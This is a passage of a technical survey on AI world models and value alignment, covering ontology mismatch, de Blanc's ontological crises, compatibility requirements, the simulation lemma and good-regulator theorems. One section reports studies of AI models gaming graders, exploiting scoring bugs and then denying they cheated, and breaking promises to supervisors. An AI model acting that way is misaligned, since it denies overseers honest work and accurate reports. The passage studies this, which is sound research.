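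Language models make this premise look less worrying, because they use words such as "tree" and "happy" much as people do, so their world models probably contain variables close to the human ones. Developers still have to pick out the right variable and make it the system's target. Suppose they instead train a system to maximize how often a person presses an approval button. Its world model may accurately represent what the person means by a safe design for a fusion reactor, and the system may still produce a design with flaws that the person won't notice until after pressing the button.

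### Helping someone whose concepts you don't share

*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) separates Wentworth's problem from several others often conflated with it. One is that people lack the processing power to evaluate their own values fully, so it is unclear what a better evaluation would be; the hidden genocide is partly a case of this. Another is that human behaviour fits many combinations of values and beliefs, including some with the values reversed. Designers also can't write out human values in full, so they need a short specification from which a system will learn the rest. Finally, a system that aims to satisfy people may be able to do so more easily by changing what they want. Demski calls Wentworth's main concern the *ontology mismatch problem*. It would remain even if a system had extracted a person's values and beliefs exactly, because they would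 still refer to variables that the system might not use.

Demski gives the example of depression, which people talk about as a single hidden condition that causes symptoms such as low mood and poor sleep. Many psychologists, however, think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, with no underlying condition. Suppose people want to eliminate depression but can't grasp the second model, while an AI has only that model, which has no variable for depression. The AI could probably treat the symptoms better than people could. But if it tries to pursue the human goal, it might persuade people that depression is gone, or use the cruder human model and give patients poor treatment.

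Wentworth's remedy is to look for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski thinks this is close but not quite right, partly because there may be no good translation, in which case the AI should fail gracefully instead of using the least bad one. Demski proposes instead that the AI plan with a model that the person being helped believes tracks what they care about. Specifically, the person must believe that the AI's estimate of a variable they care about is robustly correlated with its true value. Correlation with the person's own estimate isn't enough, because the AI could achieve that by fooling the person.

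This standard allows the AI to know more than the person does. Someone may trust an outstanding psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed they are over their own, without understanding the psychiatrist's theory. Similarly, a vase owner might trust a weight sensor in the table more than a glance from the doorway. However, the standard depends on the person's judgement of whom to trust, and people sometimes trust quacks.

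### Carrying a goal into a new model

The same mismatch can arise within one agent when it learns. An *ontological crisis* occurs when an agent replaces its ontology and its goal is no longer well defined in the new one. De Blanc imagines an agent with a classical-physics ontology whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. That goal refers to the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum ontology that contains no atoms, it can no longer evaluate the goal.

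De Blanc's solution applies to models with finitely many hidden states. Let $O_0$ be the old set of states, $O_1$ the new one, and $U: O_0 \to \mathbb{R}$ the agent's utility function. The method looks for a map $\phi$ that takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The new utility function is the composition $U \circ \phi$, which gives a new state the average utility of the old states that correspond to it:

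$$(U \circ \phi)(s) = \sum_{o \in O_0} \phi(o \mid s)\, U(o).$$

If $O_0$ is a person's model and $O_1$ is an AI's, the formula also describes the translation that Wentworth wants. But de Blanc's way of finding $\phi$ assumes that both models have the same actions and observations, which is rarely true of a person and a robot.

The map must meet three criteria. It must depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are identical except for names, it must match their states exactly, and if they are nearly identical, it must come close to doing so. De Blanc reasons that the models should resemble each other because they describe the same reality.

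To make "close" precise, de Blanc introduces a second map, $\phi^{-1}$, from old states to new ones, which need not be a true inverse. Together the maps should come as near as possible to a *bisimulation*, in which each model can simulate the other. Let $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ be the matrices of transition probabilities for action $x$ in the old and new models. Translating a new state into the old model, applying the old transition probabilities and translating the result back should give roughly the effect of $x$ in the new model. So $\phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi$ should be close to $T_1^x$, and similarly $\phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}$ should be close to $T_0^x$. The maps should also approximately preserve observation probabilities. If the matrices $A_0$ and $A_1$ give the probability of each observation in each state, then $A_0\phi$ should be close to $A_1$, and $A_1\phi^{-1}$ to $A_0$.

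De Blanc measures closeness by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$, which is 0 when an approximation $q$ equals the true distribution $p$ and grows as $q$ gives less probability to what happens under $p$. Each column of a matrix is a probability distribution, so $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ can stand for the sum of the divergences of all columns. The method chooses the two maps to minimize

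$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

(The formula printed in the paper has extra factors in the two observation terms that don't fit the sizes of the matrices. This version follows the paper's prose.)

The test case is the corridor that turns out to have five places instead of four. The agent can move one place left or right at a time, and wants to stand at the right end. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points and found several local optima. The second column below shows the map from the best one, and the third shows the resulting utilities. The last column shows how the same map would translate a different goal, standing in the third place from the left.

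| New place | Old place under $\phi$ | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The simulation is only approximate. In the five-place corridor, a step right from place 2 always leads to place 3, but the translated prediction gives place 3 a probability of 0.28 and place 4 a probability of 0.72. This mismatch adds $-\ln 0.283 \approx 1.26$ to the total. De Blanc's agent still ends up with the obvious goal of standing at the right end.

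### Where the map gives arbitrary answers

In the old corridor, the third place is both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor these are different places, and the last column shows that the map sends the agent to place 4, one step from the right end. That would be correct if the agent's designer wanted it near the right-hand door, but wrong if the designer wanted it two steps from the left-hand one. The old utility function is the same in both cases, so no method that uses only the two models and that function can get both right.

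When the old concept has no counterpart in the new model, the method still produces a utility. For example, an old model might have two states, one in which the ghosts of one's ancestors are happy, with utility 1, and one in which they are unhappy, with utility 0. Burning incense makes them happy with probability 0.9, and doing nothing with probability 0.2. The new model has a single state, without ghosts. The divergences are smallest when $\phi$ translates that state as "happy" with the average probability, 0.55. The new utility is then 0.55 whatever the agent does, so the agent stops burning incense. This value depends on how the designer listed the actions, and would be 0.43 if the list included a second way of doing nothing. That doesn't matter here, because a constant utility can't affect any choice, but it could matter if the agent could choose between states that have a counterpart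 in the old model and states that don't.

Colthurst (2013) raises a similar objection for cases where the new model makes finer distinctions. Suppose an agent's world is a line with positions 0 to 9, where higher positions are better, and it then discovers 100 positions where it had seen 10. If $\phi$ rounds down to the old position, the agent becomes indifferent between positions 90 and 99, although it presumably wants to reach 99. A reader replied that $\phi$ is probabilistic and so need not produce steps. This holds in de Blanc's corridor, where old utilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become about 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4, with no two places tied. But the new utilities are not evenly spaced, and the structure of the models doesn't show whether they should be.

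Colthurst would add a prior over utility functions. The agent would choose the most probable function for which the average utility of the new states corresponding to each old state equals that old state's utility. The prior would express *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences, such as a liking for smooth or simple utility functions. Colthurst insists that designers must supply these. If a robot is cautious about gambling with one resource and then discovers another, the two models don't determine whether it should also be cautious with the new resource.

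### Whether an agent ever has to change its ontology

De Blanc assumes that an agent replaces one ontology with another, which an ideal Bayesian agent never does. If its designers wrote its prior over hypotheses and its utility function in the same terms, the utility function already assigns a utility to every outcome under every hypothesis the agent can come to believe. Surprising evidence shifts probability from some hypotheses to others. If no hypothesis fits the evidence, the agent makes increasingly poor predictions, but its goal stays well defined.

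This is correct, but the designers then face the crisis instead of the agent. An agent that can think only in terms of classical atoms will describe a quantum world as a contorted arrangement of atoms, and its utility function will keep scoring that description. The score may no longer match what the designers wanted.

A better version of the idea makes the shared ontology very loose. The designers fix only the few states that the goal needs and leave most of the transition probabilities open. Each detailed hypothesis comes with a map from its own states to these fixed ones, and the agent uses that map to evaluate its states. For the corridor, the fixed states could be "at the right end" and "elsewhere". Corridors with four, five or a hundred places all fit, and the goal carries over without any search for a best match. This is still de Blanc's composition, but the designers supply the maps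 before the agent starts to learn. De Blanc suggests something similar, in which the utility function is automatically translated into every ontology in a family before the agent is turned on. The designers still have to decide which distinctions to fix, and fixing only the two ends of the corridor would not help an agent with the third-place goal.

### Whether translation is itself a question of values

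In the third-place example, the right translation depends on why the designer wanted the agent there. Some writers conclude that no general rule for matching models could determine how to translate a person's values from one model to another, because the answer depends on those values.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* argues for part of this with an imaginary species that values warmth for its own sake and then learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. One member might conclude that there is no real warmth and stop caring about it. Another might conclude that warmth consists of moving particles and care about them. Both positions are coherent and consistent with the same science, so neither coherence nor science can decide between them. Arbital recommends the second position as a default, meaning that if X turns out to consist of Y, people should feel about Y as they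 felt about X. But the default gives no clear answer when one concept turns out to cover two different things, as it would if the species had used a single concept for the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fire.

Demski illustrates the point with a society whose members say they should be honest, work hard and not murder relatives because this keeps their ancestors' ghosts happy. If they learned that there are no ghosts, they could keep these values and drop the explanation, drop every value they had explained by ghosts, or try to work out which values they would have held anyway. They might not trust their first reaction and might want help thinking it through. De Blanc's method, applied to the ghosts' happiness as above, would drop the value without consulting anyone.

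A similar argument applies to beliefs. If a person distrusts an AI's model, plans based on it will look bad to them even when the AI has their utility function right. For example, an AI that believes the moon is made of cheese might propose an expedition to mine it. So the person has reason to want an AI that starts from their prior as well as their goals. If the AI has good evidence, starting from the person's prior loses nothing, because updating that prior on the evidence should lead to the same conclusion. The AI can still do better than the person because it has more data and computing power. Many people find this proposal alarming because human beliefs are often badly wrong. The usual answer is that the AI should use the beliefs people would endorse on reflection, but working those out is also a hard problem.

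Those who hope for a general rule reply that most human concepts, unlike that of a ghost, match something in the world. Wentworth observes that the concept of a tree refers to a pattern found all over the Earth. Even an alien with a very different model could recognize this pattern, because studying one tree helps to predict others. Colthurst adds that the evidence for a new ontology often includes a way to translate from the old one, as special relativity came with rules for combining velocities. On this view, a good rule would match concepts wherever the world supports a match and leave only the remaining cases, reported as failures, to human judgement. A later section gives the conditions that guarantee such a match.

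However, an AI may be unable to tell when to report failure without knowing what people value. Suppose that a surgical robot could turn every molecule in a dog's body into its mirror image. The dog's organs would look and work normally, but it would starve because it could no longer digest any food on Earth. A diamond put through the same process would be as good as before. A rule that flagged mirror-imaging as doubtful for dogs but not for diamonds would need to reflect what people want from each. An AI could avoid many such problems by refusing all strange cases and choosing plans whose results are clear in human terms. That seems a sensible precaution, but it could miss cases like the dog's, which would seem clear to an owner who had never heard of mirror-image molecules.

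Both sides accept that people have to decide what to do about ghosts and that trees are an easy case. They disagree about how many of the things people care about are like ghosts. The literature offers little evidence on this because, as Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) points out, writers typically choose examples in which it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis.

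## Four meanings of "compatible with human goals"

A world model could be called compatible if an engineer can translate the owner's goal into the robot's terms. But a robot with such a model might still predict breakages badly, or predict them well and break the vases anyway.

No definition of this compatibility is widely accepted. The closest established term is value alignment. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 articles on value alignment and finds that their definitions, when they give one, are "diverse and often shallow". *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) scores rules of behaviour by how far they move the world towards states that people prefer. It takes the possible changes between states as given, so the score doesn't depend on whether an agent's model of those changes is right. It also calls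 defining value alignment an open challenge.

Published work does contain at least four separable requirements. Grouping them as below is a convenience, not an established taxonomy.

### The four requirements

A human goal is *expressible* in a model if the model never gives the same state to two situations that the person values differently. Formally, let $\phi(x)$ be the model's state for a full situation $x$. The goal $u$ is expressible if $u(x) = f(\phi(x))$ for some function $f$. The dirt-only model fails because it gives a clean room the same state whether the vase is whole or broken. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that what people can value depends on the concepts they use, and that systems that infer values while ignoring those concepts make systematic errors.

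General-purpose safety penalties don't remove the need for expressibility. Some researchers penalize an agent for making states unreachable, or reward it for preserving people's power to influence outcomes. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) points out that these calculations all require a model that already contains the relevant people, options and consequences. In the dirt-only model, breaking a vase incurs no penalty for irreversible change.

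A model is *sufficient for planning* if the best plan made with it achieves the human's goal almost as well as the best possible plan would. The planner aims at that goal, or at as much of it as the model can express. Whether a model is sufficient depends on its probabilities as well as the distinctions it makes.

Expressibility only says that some function $f$ exists. For a *translation* to be *available*, somebody who needs it must be able to find it. A robot's raw camera recordings may contain everything its owner cares about, but finding the owner's concepts in them could take an impractical number of labelled examples. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, give what is probably the closest published formal definition. They write $\phi_R(o_R)$ and $\phi_H(o_H)$ for the representations that the robot and the human form from their observations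 of the same events $s$, and measure alignment by

$$\psi(\phi_R, \phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_s \big\| F^{T}\phi_R(o_R) - \phi_H(o_H) \big\|^2 - \lambda \dim(\Phi_R).$$

The first term is the error left by the best linear map $F$ from the robot's representation to the human's. Bobu and colleagues allow only linear maps because a robot can learn them from few examples. The second term, whose weight $\lambda$ the designer chooses, penalizes large representations, which tend to pick up irrelevant correlations. In one comparison, features that people had taught the robot one at a time produced about a third as much error as raw observations, but this advantage disappeared when the learned features were noisy. The measure covers expressibility and ease of translation but not prediction. A robot that labels every vase correctly gets the same score whether or not it predicts that vases will break.

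Finally, the agent's *own plan* is *acceptable* if the plan it prefers under its own goal loses little when judged by the human's goal. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) defines a related condition for tasks with no randomness. A stated goal is misaligned if, according to the robot's model, some sequence of actions would achieve it without achieving what the person really wants. In the paper's example, a user asks for tea and expects good leaves, but the robot takes poor ones from the bottom of the cupboard because they are nearest. Alignment in this sense is stricter than acceptability because it depends on every plan that would satisfy the request, including plans the robot would never choose.

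### Where the owner's loss comes from

The cleaning robot example shows that these requirements are distinct. To the owner, the best plan is worth 0.85 per room if the robot can tell which rooms contain vases and 0.80 if it can't, while the robot's own plan is worth 0.65. The missing variable accounts for 0.05 of the total 0.20 loss, and the wrong goal accounts for the other 0.15.

An engineer could recover the 0.15 without changing the model. When the robot uses the fast method in every room, broken vases reduce the value to the owner by an average of 0.25, so the engineer could deduct 0.25 from the reward whenever the robot uses that method. The dirt-only model would then predict 0.65 for the fast method and 0.80 for the slow one, and the robot would switch to the slow method. The engineer would use knowledge about vases to set the deduction, but the robot's model would still contain no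 information about them.

The split depends on the order of repair. The missing variable accounts for 0.05 of the loss only if the engineer first improves the reward as far as the old model allows. If the engineer adds vases to the model first, the owner gains nothing, because the robot still gets no reward for leaving a vase unbroken. Correcting the reward afterwards recovers the full 0.20.

The two kinds of loss also occur separately in practice. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes self-driving cars in Boston that stopped because gulls standing in the street would not move. The cars' makers had programmed them not to run into obstacles, which passengers also want. The cars lacked the knowledge that edging forward startles birds into leaving, and engineers later added it.

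Small changes to the example produce other combinations. If the fast method left a room clean with probability 0.7 instead of 0.9, the robot would choose the slow method everywhere, which is also best for the owner. The dirt-only model would then be sufficient for planning, although it still couldn't express the owner's goal. With the original probability of 0.9, a model that includes vases but gives them no chance of breaking can express the goal perfectly, but a planner that uses it to pursue that goal picks the fast method and loses the owner 0.20.

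In the table, a plan is acceptable, and a model is sufficient, if the owner loses at most 0.05 compared with the best possible plan. The robot is rewarded only for clean rooms, except in the last row.

| Robot | Goal expressible | Sufficient for planning | Translation available | Own plan acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt-only model | No | No | No | No |
| Dirt-only model, fast method cleans with probability 0.7 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
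| Labelled vases with no chance of breaking | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Accurate model of vases in a network nobody has decoded | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Accurate model of vases with clear labels | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accurate but undecoded model, reward matches the owner's goal | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The last robot shows that a model can serve the robot's owner well even if no one can read it. But if the owner's goal changed, no one could state the new goal in the model's terms, so the makers would have to retrain the robot.

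### From accurate predictions to good plans

A model that can express a goal is also sufficient for planning if its probabilities are accurate enough. A convenient measure of accuracy is *total variation* distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If a vase breaks with probability 0.5 and the model assigns it probability 0.48 but is otherwise correct, the distance is 0.02.

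Suppose that a task lasts $H$ steps and that, at every step, the model's distribution over its next state is within $e$ of the true one, whatever the history and the agent's action. Suppose also that the human goal assigns a utility between 0 and 1 to each possible sequence of the model's states. If a planner uses the model to choose the best plan for that goal, its regret is at most $2He$.

To prove this, take any plan $\pi$ and compare its true expected utility $V(\pi)$ with the model's prediction $\hat V(\pi)$. Replace the true probabilities with the model's, one step at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of any set of outcomes by at most $e$, so all $H$ of them together change it by at most $He$. The expectation of a utility between 0 and 1 can't move by more than that, so $V(\pi)$ and $\hat V(\pi)$ differ by at most $He$. Now let $\pi^*$ be the plan that is really best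 and $\hat\pi$ the plan that looks best in the model. Then

$$V(\pi^*) \;\le\; \hat V(\pi^*) + He \;\le\; \hat V(\hat\pi) + He \;\le\; V(\hat\pi) + 2He.$$

The middle inequality holds because no plan looks better than $\hat\pi$ in the model.

With $e = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, the bound is 0.2, so an error of 0.001 at each step could reduce utility by up to a fifth of its range.

This is a version of the *simulation lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, sharpen it by tracking the overlap between the true and predicted distributions. At least a fraction $1-e$ of the overlap remains after each step, so the distance after $H$ steps is at most $1-(1-e)^H$. For the numbers above, this lowers the bound on regret only from 0.2 to 0.19. With $e = 0.005$, it lowers the bound from 1, which is no guarantee,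 to 0.79. They also show that a predicted value can be wrong by as much as their bound allows. In their example, a good state lasts forever, but the model gives it a small chance of ending at every step. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that better guarantees must come from changing what models learn to predict, since the analysis can't be tightened further.

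The model doesn't need to be accurate everywhere. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that averages the error over the situations a plan visits in the model, so a robot doesn't need to model rooms it never enters. But the proof above compares two plans, and the model has to be accurate for both. A robot that has always used the fast method may predict that method's results perfectly and still reject the slow method because it is wrong about the slow method's results.

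The bound can also be very pessimistic. In a room with a vase, the slow method is better for the owner whenever the fast method's risk of breakage exceeds 0.1. The true risk is 0.5, so a model with an estimate of 0.15 would be badly wrong but still lead to the right choice.

### When success forces compatibility

Let $S$ be the set of models that meet the agent's success standard and $C$ the set of models that are compatible with the human goal. Forced compatibility means that

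$$S \subseteq C.$$

A model meets the standard if planning with it gives regret of at most $\delta$ on every goal in the task family. Adding goals to the family can only remove models from $S$, the set of models that meet the standard, just as adding value functions shrinks the class of value-equivalent models that Grimm and colleagues studied. Whether $S$ ever fits inside $C$, the set of compatible models, depends on which requirement defines $C$.

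If "compatible" means sufficient for planning with a regret of at most $\delta$, the inclusion holds trivially whenever the human goal belongs to the task family, because the success standard already requires good plans for that goal. The result extends to nearby goals outside the family. If the human goal never differs from some tested goal by more than $\eta$, an agent that pursues the tested goal has a regret of at most $\delta + 2\eta$, measured by the human goal.

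Even the trivial case needs a standard that applies to each goal separately. Engineers often report an average, but an agent that fails completely at one of a hundred equally common goals can still have an average regret of 0.01, if regret on each goal is scored from 0 to 1.

The inclusion fails if the human goal depends on a variable that no task tests. If the dirt-only model is completed with vases that never break, it still meets a standard concerned only with dirt, but a planner that uses it for the owner's goal will choose the fast method. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) treats this kind of gap as normal. People care about more attributes of the world than anyone can list for a robot, so the robot's objective covers only some of them. The failure occurs only if the variable doesn't affect anything the tasks measure. If broken vases left shards that counted as dirt, cleaning tasks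 would test for breakages indirectly.

An available translation is harder to ensure. An engineer could scramble the labels of the model's internal states and adjust the planner to match, and the robot would behave as before. A standard based only on behaviour in cleaning tasks would give both versions the same score, although the owner could read only one of them. Makers who want a readable model would have to test for readability, for example by scoring the robot's answers to questions about vases.

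### Knowing a goal and pursuing it

No accuracy condition on the world model can guarantee that the agent's plan is acceptable, unless every plan is. Two agents could plan with the same perfect model, one to maximize $u$ and the other to minimize it. Both would meet every accuracy condition, yet the second would seek the outcomes that the first avoids. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. A friendly goal isn't enough either, because a pizza drone whose map mislabels a motorway as the customer's address will leave the pizza on the motorway.

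Even if an agent's world model includes what people want, the agent won't necessarily do what they want, because it can use that information for any purpose. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes models that cheated on METR's tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the set-up. The models showed awareness that users didn't want this, and they disavowed cheating when asked about it.

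Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's language model o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

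The copies of a late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the grader supposedly rewarded completion, and 9 per cent of the time when it supposedly rewarded honesty. In both conditions, they mostly did what the grader supposedly rewarded, which the leadership didn't want. For an earlier version the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so this tendency grew during training. The experiment shows that a model can take in what its developers want and act on something else. It doesn't show how common this is in released models, because those receive safety training and the trend varied in strength across other tests.

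### Whether goals and models can be separated

The argument assumes that an agent has a goal and a model, and that one could change without the other. Levine notes that goals and beliefs still lack precise definitions. In *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, a goal is a probability distribution over the observations the agent would like to receive. An agent whose goal distribution puts nearly all its weight on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising, so it puts on a coat. Levine describes this kind of goal as a prediction that the agent works to make true. If goals are predictions, it may seem arbitrary to say that accuracy applies to the model but not to the goal.

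Mathematically, however, active inference keeps the goal distribution $g$ separate from the agent's model of how actions change the world. The formula $u = \sum_t \log g(x_t)$ turns $g$ into an ordinary utility function of the observations $x_t$, and an engineer could change $g$ and get different plans from the same model. Requiring $g$ to be accurate would not help either. Levine explains that if the agent's forecast replaced its goal, minimizing expected surprise would send the agent to the most predictable place it could find, such as a dark and quiet room.

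The objection is stronger when an observer sees only behaviour. If a robot uses the fast method in every room, its goal may give no weight to vases, or it may share the owner's goal but wrongly predict that vases never break. As Levine says, the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of model and goal. The owner's loss could be split into 0.05 and 0.15 only because the example specified the robot's model and reward separately. If a network's model is implicit, there may be no way to keep the model and use it to plan for a different goal. It is then unclear how "sufficient for planning" would apply to the network.

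This limits three of the four requirements, but it doesn't show that accuracy is enough. The owner loses 0.20 per room with either robot. If nobody can divide an agent into a goal and a model, a guarantee that its plans are acceptable has to cover the whole agent.

Experiments can also partly separate a wrong prediction from indifference. If both robots watched a few vases break, the one with the wrong prediction would switch to the slow method, while the indifferent one would carry on. Højmark and colleagues used the same idea when they used invented documents to change what o3 had learned about its grader, then measured how its behaviour changed. Their conclusion about what the model pursued rests on the assumption that the documents changed its beliefs but not its goals.

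## When success forces an accurate model of visible states

A robot that only cleans can succeed without knowing anything about vases. Harder or more varied tasks might close such gaps in an agent's knowledge, because an agent can hardly control what it doesn't understand. Researchers have proved several versions of this idea for agents that see the full state of their environment. How much each version shows depends on which tasks the agent must succeed at.

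### The good regulator theorem

The best-known version of this idea is the title of a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model ...". A regulator keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does with a room. The idea has influenced control theory and cognitive science, but the paper's theorem is much weaker than its title suggests.

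As Richens and colleagues explain, Conant and Ashby show, under several strong assumptions, that a regulator that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy, which always responds to the same state with the same action. They call this policy a model. But a deterministic policy can assign the same action to every state. The cleaning robot's rule of using the fast method in every room has the form they call a model, although it contains no information about the rooms.

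Even the word "every" is too strong, because the theorem covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They prove a replacement that covers every good regulator. They count an agent as a good regulator if there is some set of acceptable joint states that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. An observer can always interpret such an agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that the agent updates using its sensor readings.

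Because the new theorem is so general, the beliefs may be trivial. For instance, an agent with only one internal state always has the same belief. The beliefs also depend on which states the observer counts as acceptable, so another observer might attribute different beliefs to the same agent. The theorem therefore holds for the cleaning robot too, but it gives the owner no reason to expect the robot's beliefs to be about vases.

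### Changed environments and causal models

To reach a stronger conclusion, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) requires more of the agent, which must keep making good decisions when somebody changes the environment. A *causal model* consists of variables, arrows that show which variables directly influence which, and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. Unlike a table of correlations, it predicts what will happen if someone intervenes to set a variable's value.

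The theorem concerns decisions that don't affect the environment, such as forecasts. The earlier choice of whether to move a vase to a shelf before cleaning also fits, because moving the vase doesn't change the risk that the robot will bump the table. Suppose moving the vase is half as bad as breaking it, so the robot should move it whenever the risk exceeds 0.5. Let the unknown risk be $p$. An experimenter announces that somebody will jolt the table on purpose in a fraction $q$ of rooms, which raises the total risk to $q + (1-q)p$. If the robot always chooses well, it will start moving vases when this total passes 0.5. If that happens at $q = 0.375$, the experimenter can work out from the robot's choices alone that $p = 0.2$. Intervening on other variables, such as how slippery the floor is, also lets the experimenter find out what causes bumps.

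Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision tasks of this kind, the best policies under all mixtures of such interventions determine the causal model of everything that influences the agent's utility, directly or indirectly. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but never its average, and so never affects the best decision. If the agent has a small regret $\delta$, the recovered model is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to $\delta$. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

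The theorem covers only what influences the agent's own utility, so it doesn't guarantee that a robot scored only on dirt will know about vases. It also excludes tasks in which the agent's actions change the environment, which include most planning problems. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up titled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, where "mediation" refers to actions changing the environment.

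### Goals that reveal probabilities

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goals instead. They assume the environment has finitely many states, the agent sees the state fully, and the transition probabilities never change. They also assume the agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other through some series of actions.

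The agent is a deterministic policy that chooses each action based on the goal and the history so far. Each goal consists of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state or taking a certain action, to be achieved now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of $n$ sub-goals has *depth* $n$, and a goal can also offer a choice between sequences. To count as successful, the agent must have a failure rate of at most $\delta$ on every goal up to depth $n$. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works or was trained.

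The proof relies on either-or goals, which the cleaning robot can illustrate. Suppose the robot can fetch a new vase from a cupboard whenever it breaks one. An engineer who wants to know how likely the fast method is to break a vase gives the robot this goal:

- either press the red button, then use the fast method 25 times in a room with a whole vase and break the vase at most $k$ times;
- or press the green button, then do the same and break the vase more than $k$ times.

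The robot must use the fast method each time, so it can't influence the number of breakages after it presses a button. Its only decision is which button to press. If the true probability of a breakage is 0.5, it should press green when $k$ is 5 and red when $k$ is 20. The engineer raises $k$ from 0 and notes the value $k^*$ at which the robot first presses red. A perfect robot switches at the median number of breakages, so $k^*/25$ is an estimate of the probability.

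An imperfect robot may switch a little too early or too late. But a failure rate of at most $\delta$ means that the button it presses must offer at least $(1-\delta)$ times the other button's chance of success. If $X$ is the number of breakages, then at the switch

$$P(X \le k^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta} \quad\text{and}\quad P(X \ge k^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}.$$

For $\delta = 0.04$ the right-hand side is 0.49, so $k^*$ is still very close to the median. A standard inequality, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's, limits how far such a value can be from the average. For $N$ attempts at an event of probability $P$, the distance is at most $\sqrt{NP(1-P)/(1-\delta)}$. Dividing by $N$ gives the error in the estimate. Each attempt takes two sub-goals, one for using the method in the right kind of room and one for the outcome, and the button takes one more. The depth is therefore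 $n = 2N+1$, and the bound becomes

$$\big|\hat P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where $P$ under the root stands for the true probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$.

Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome yields a complete transition model. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 probabilities to estimate. At 25 attempts each, a binary search for $k^*$ would need about five questions per probability. The engineer can do all this using only the robot's answers, without inspecting its internals.

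The bound applies even to agents that usually fail. If an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 501, its choices must still reveal every transition probability to within 0.1. Success at long goals depends so strongly on the dynamics that even poor performance requires considerable knowledge of them.

### Rare events and permanent losses

For a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.04, reasonable figures for a competent agent, the error bound is larger relative to the true probability when the event is rare. At a true probability of 0.5, the error is at most about 0.10. In the vase example the error is smaller than this, because the robot has to switch at 12 or 13 breakages, which gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52. At a true probability of 0.01, the bound is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the recovered model may assign the event a probability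 of zero.

If the fast method breaks a vase once in a hundred uses, the vase survives 25 uses with probability 0.78. The robot should therefore press the red button even when $k$ is 0, as it would if vases never broke. Any risk below about 2.7 per cent produces the same answers. The engineer needs goals with 69 attempts to tell a risk of 1 per cent from zero, and goals with nearly 700,000 attempts to tell a risk of one in a million from zero.

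This is serious if the rare event does a lot of harm. Suppose the vase is an heirloom worth as much to the owner as 20 clean rooms. With a breakage risk of 0.01, the fast method is worth $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$ to the owner, and the slow method is worth 0.8. A planner that used the recovered model would value the fast method at 0.9 and choose it.

Richens and colleagues conclude that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited goal depth, may not need to learn some low-probability transitions. Their bound, however, uses only goals that count successes and failures, and other goals can target a rare event directly. Suppose the robot must either break a vase in a single use of the fast method, which has a probability of 0.01, or leave a room dirty three times in a row with the slow method. The slow method fails with probability 0.2, so three failures in a row have a probability of 0.008. A robot that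 thought breakages impossible would choose the slow method and achieve only 80 per cent of the best possible chance of success, well short of the 96 per cent that a failure rate of 0.04 requires. Including such goals in the task family therefore forces the robot to learn about rare accidents, but its makers would have to train it to cause accidents on request.

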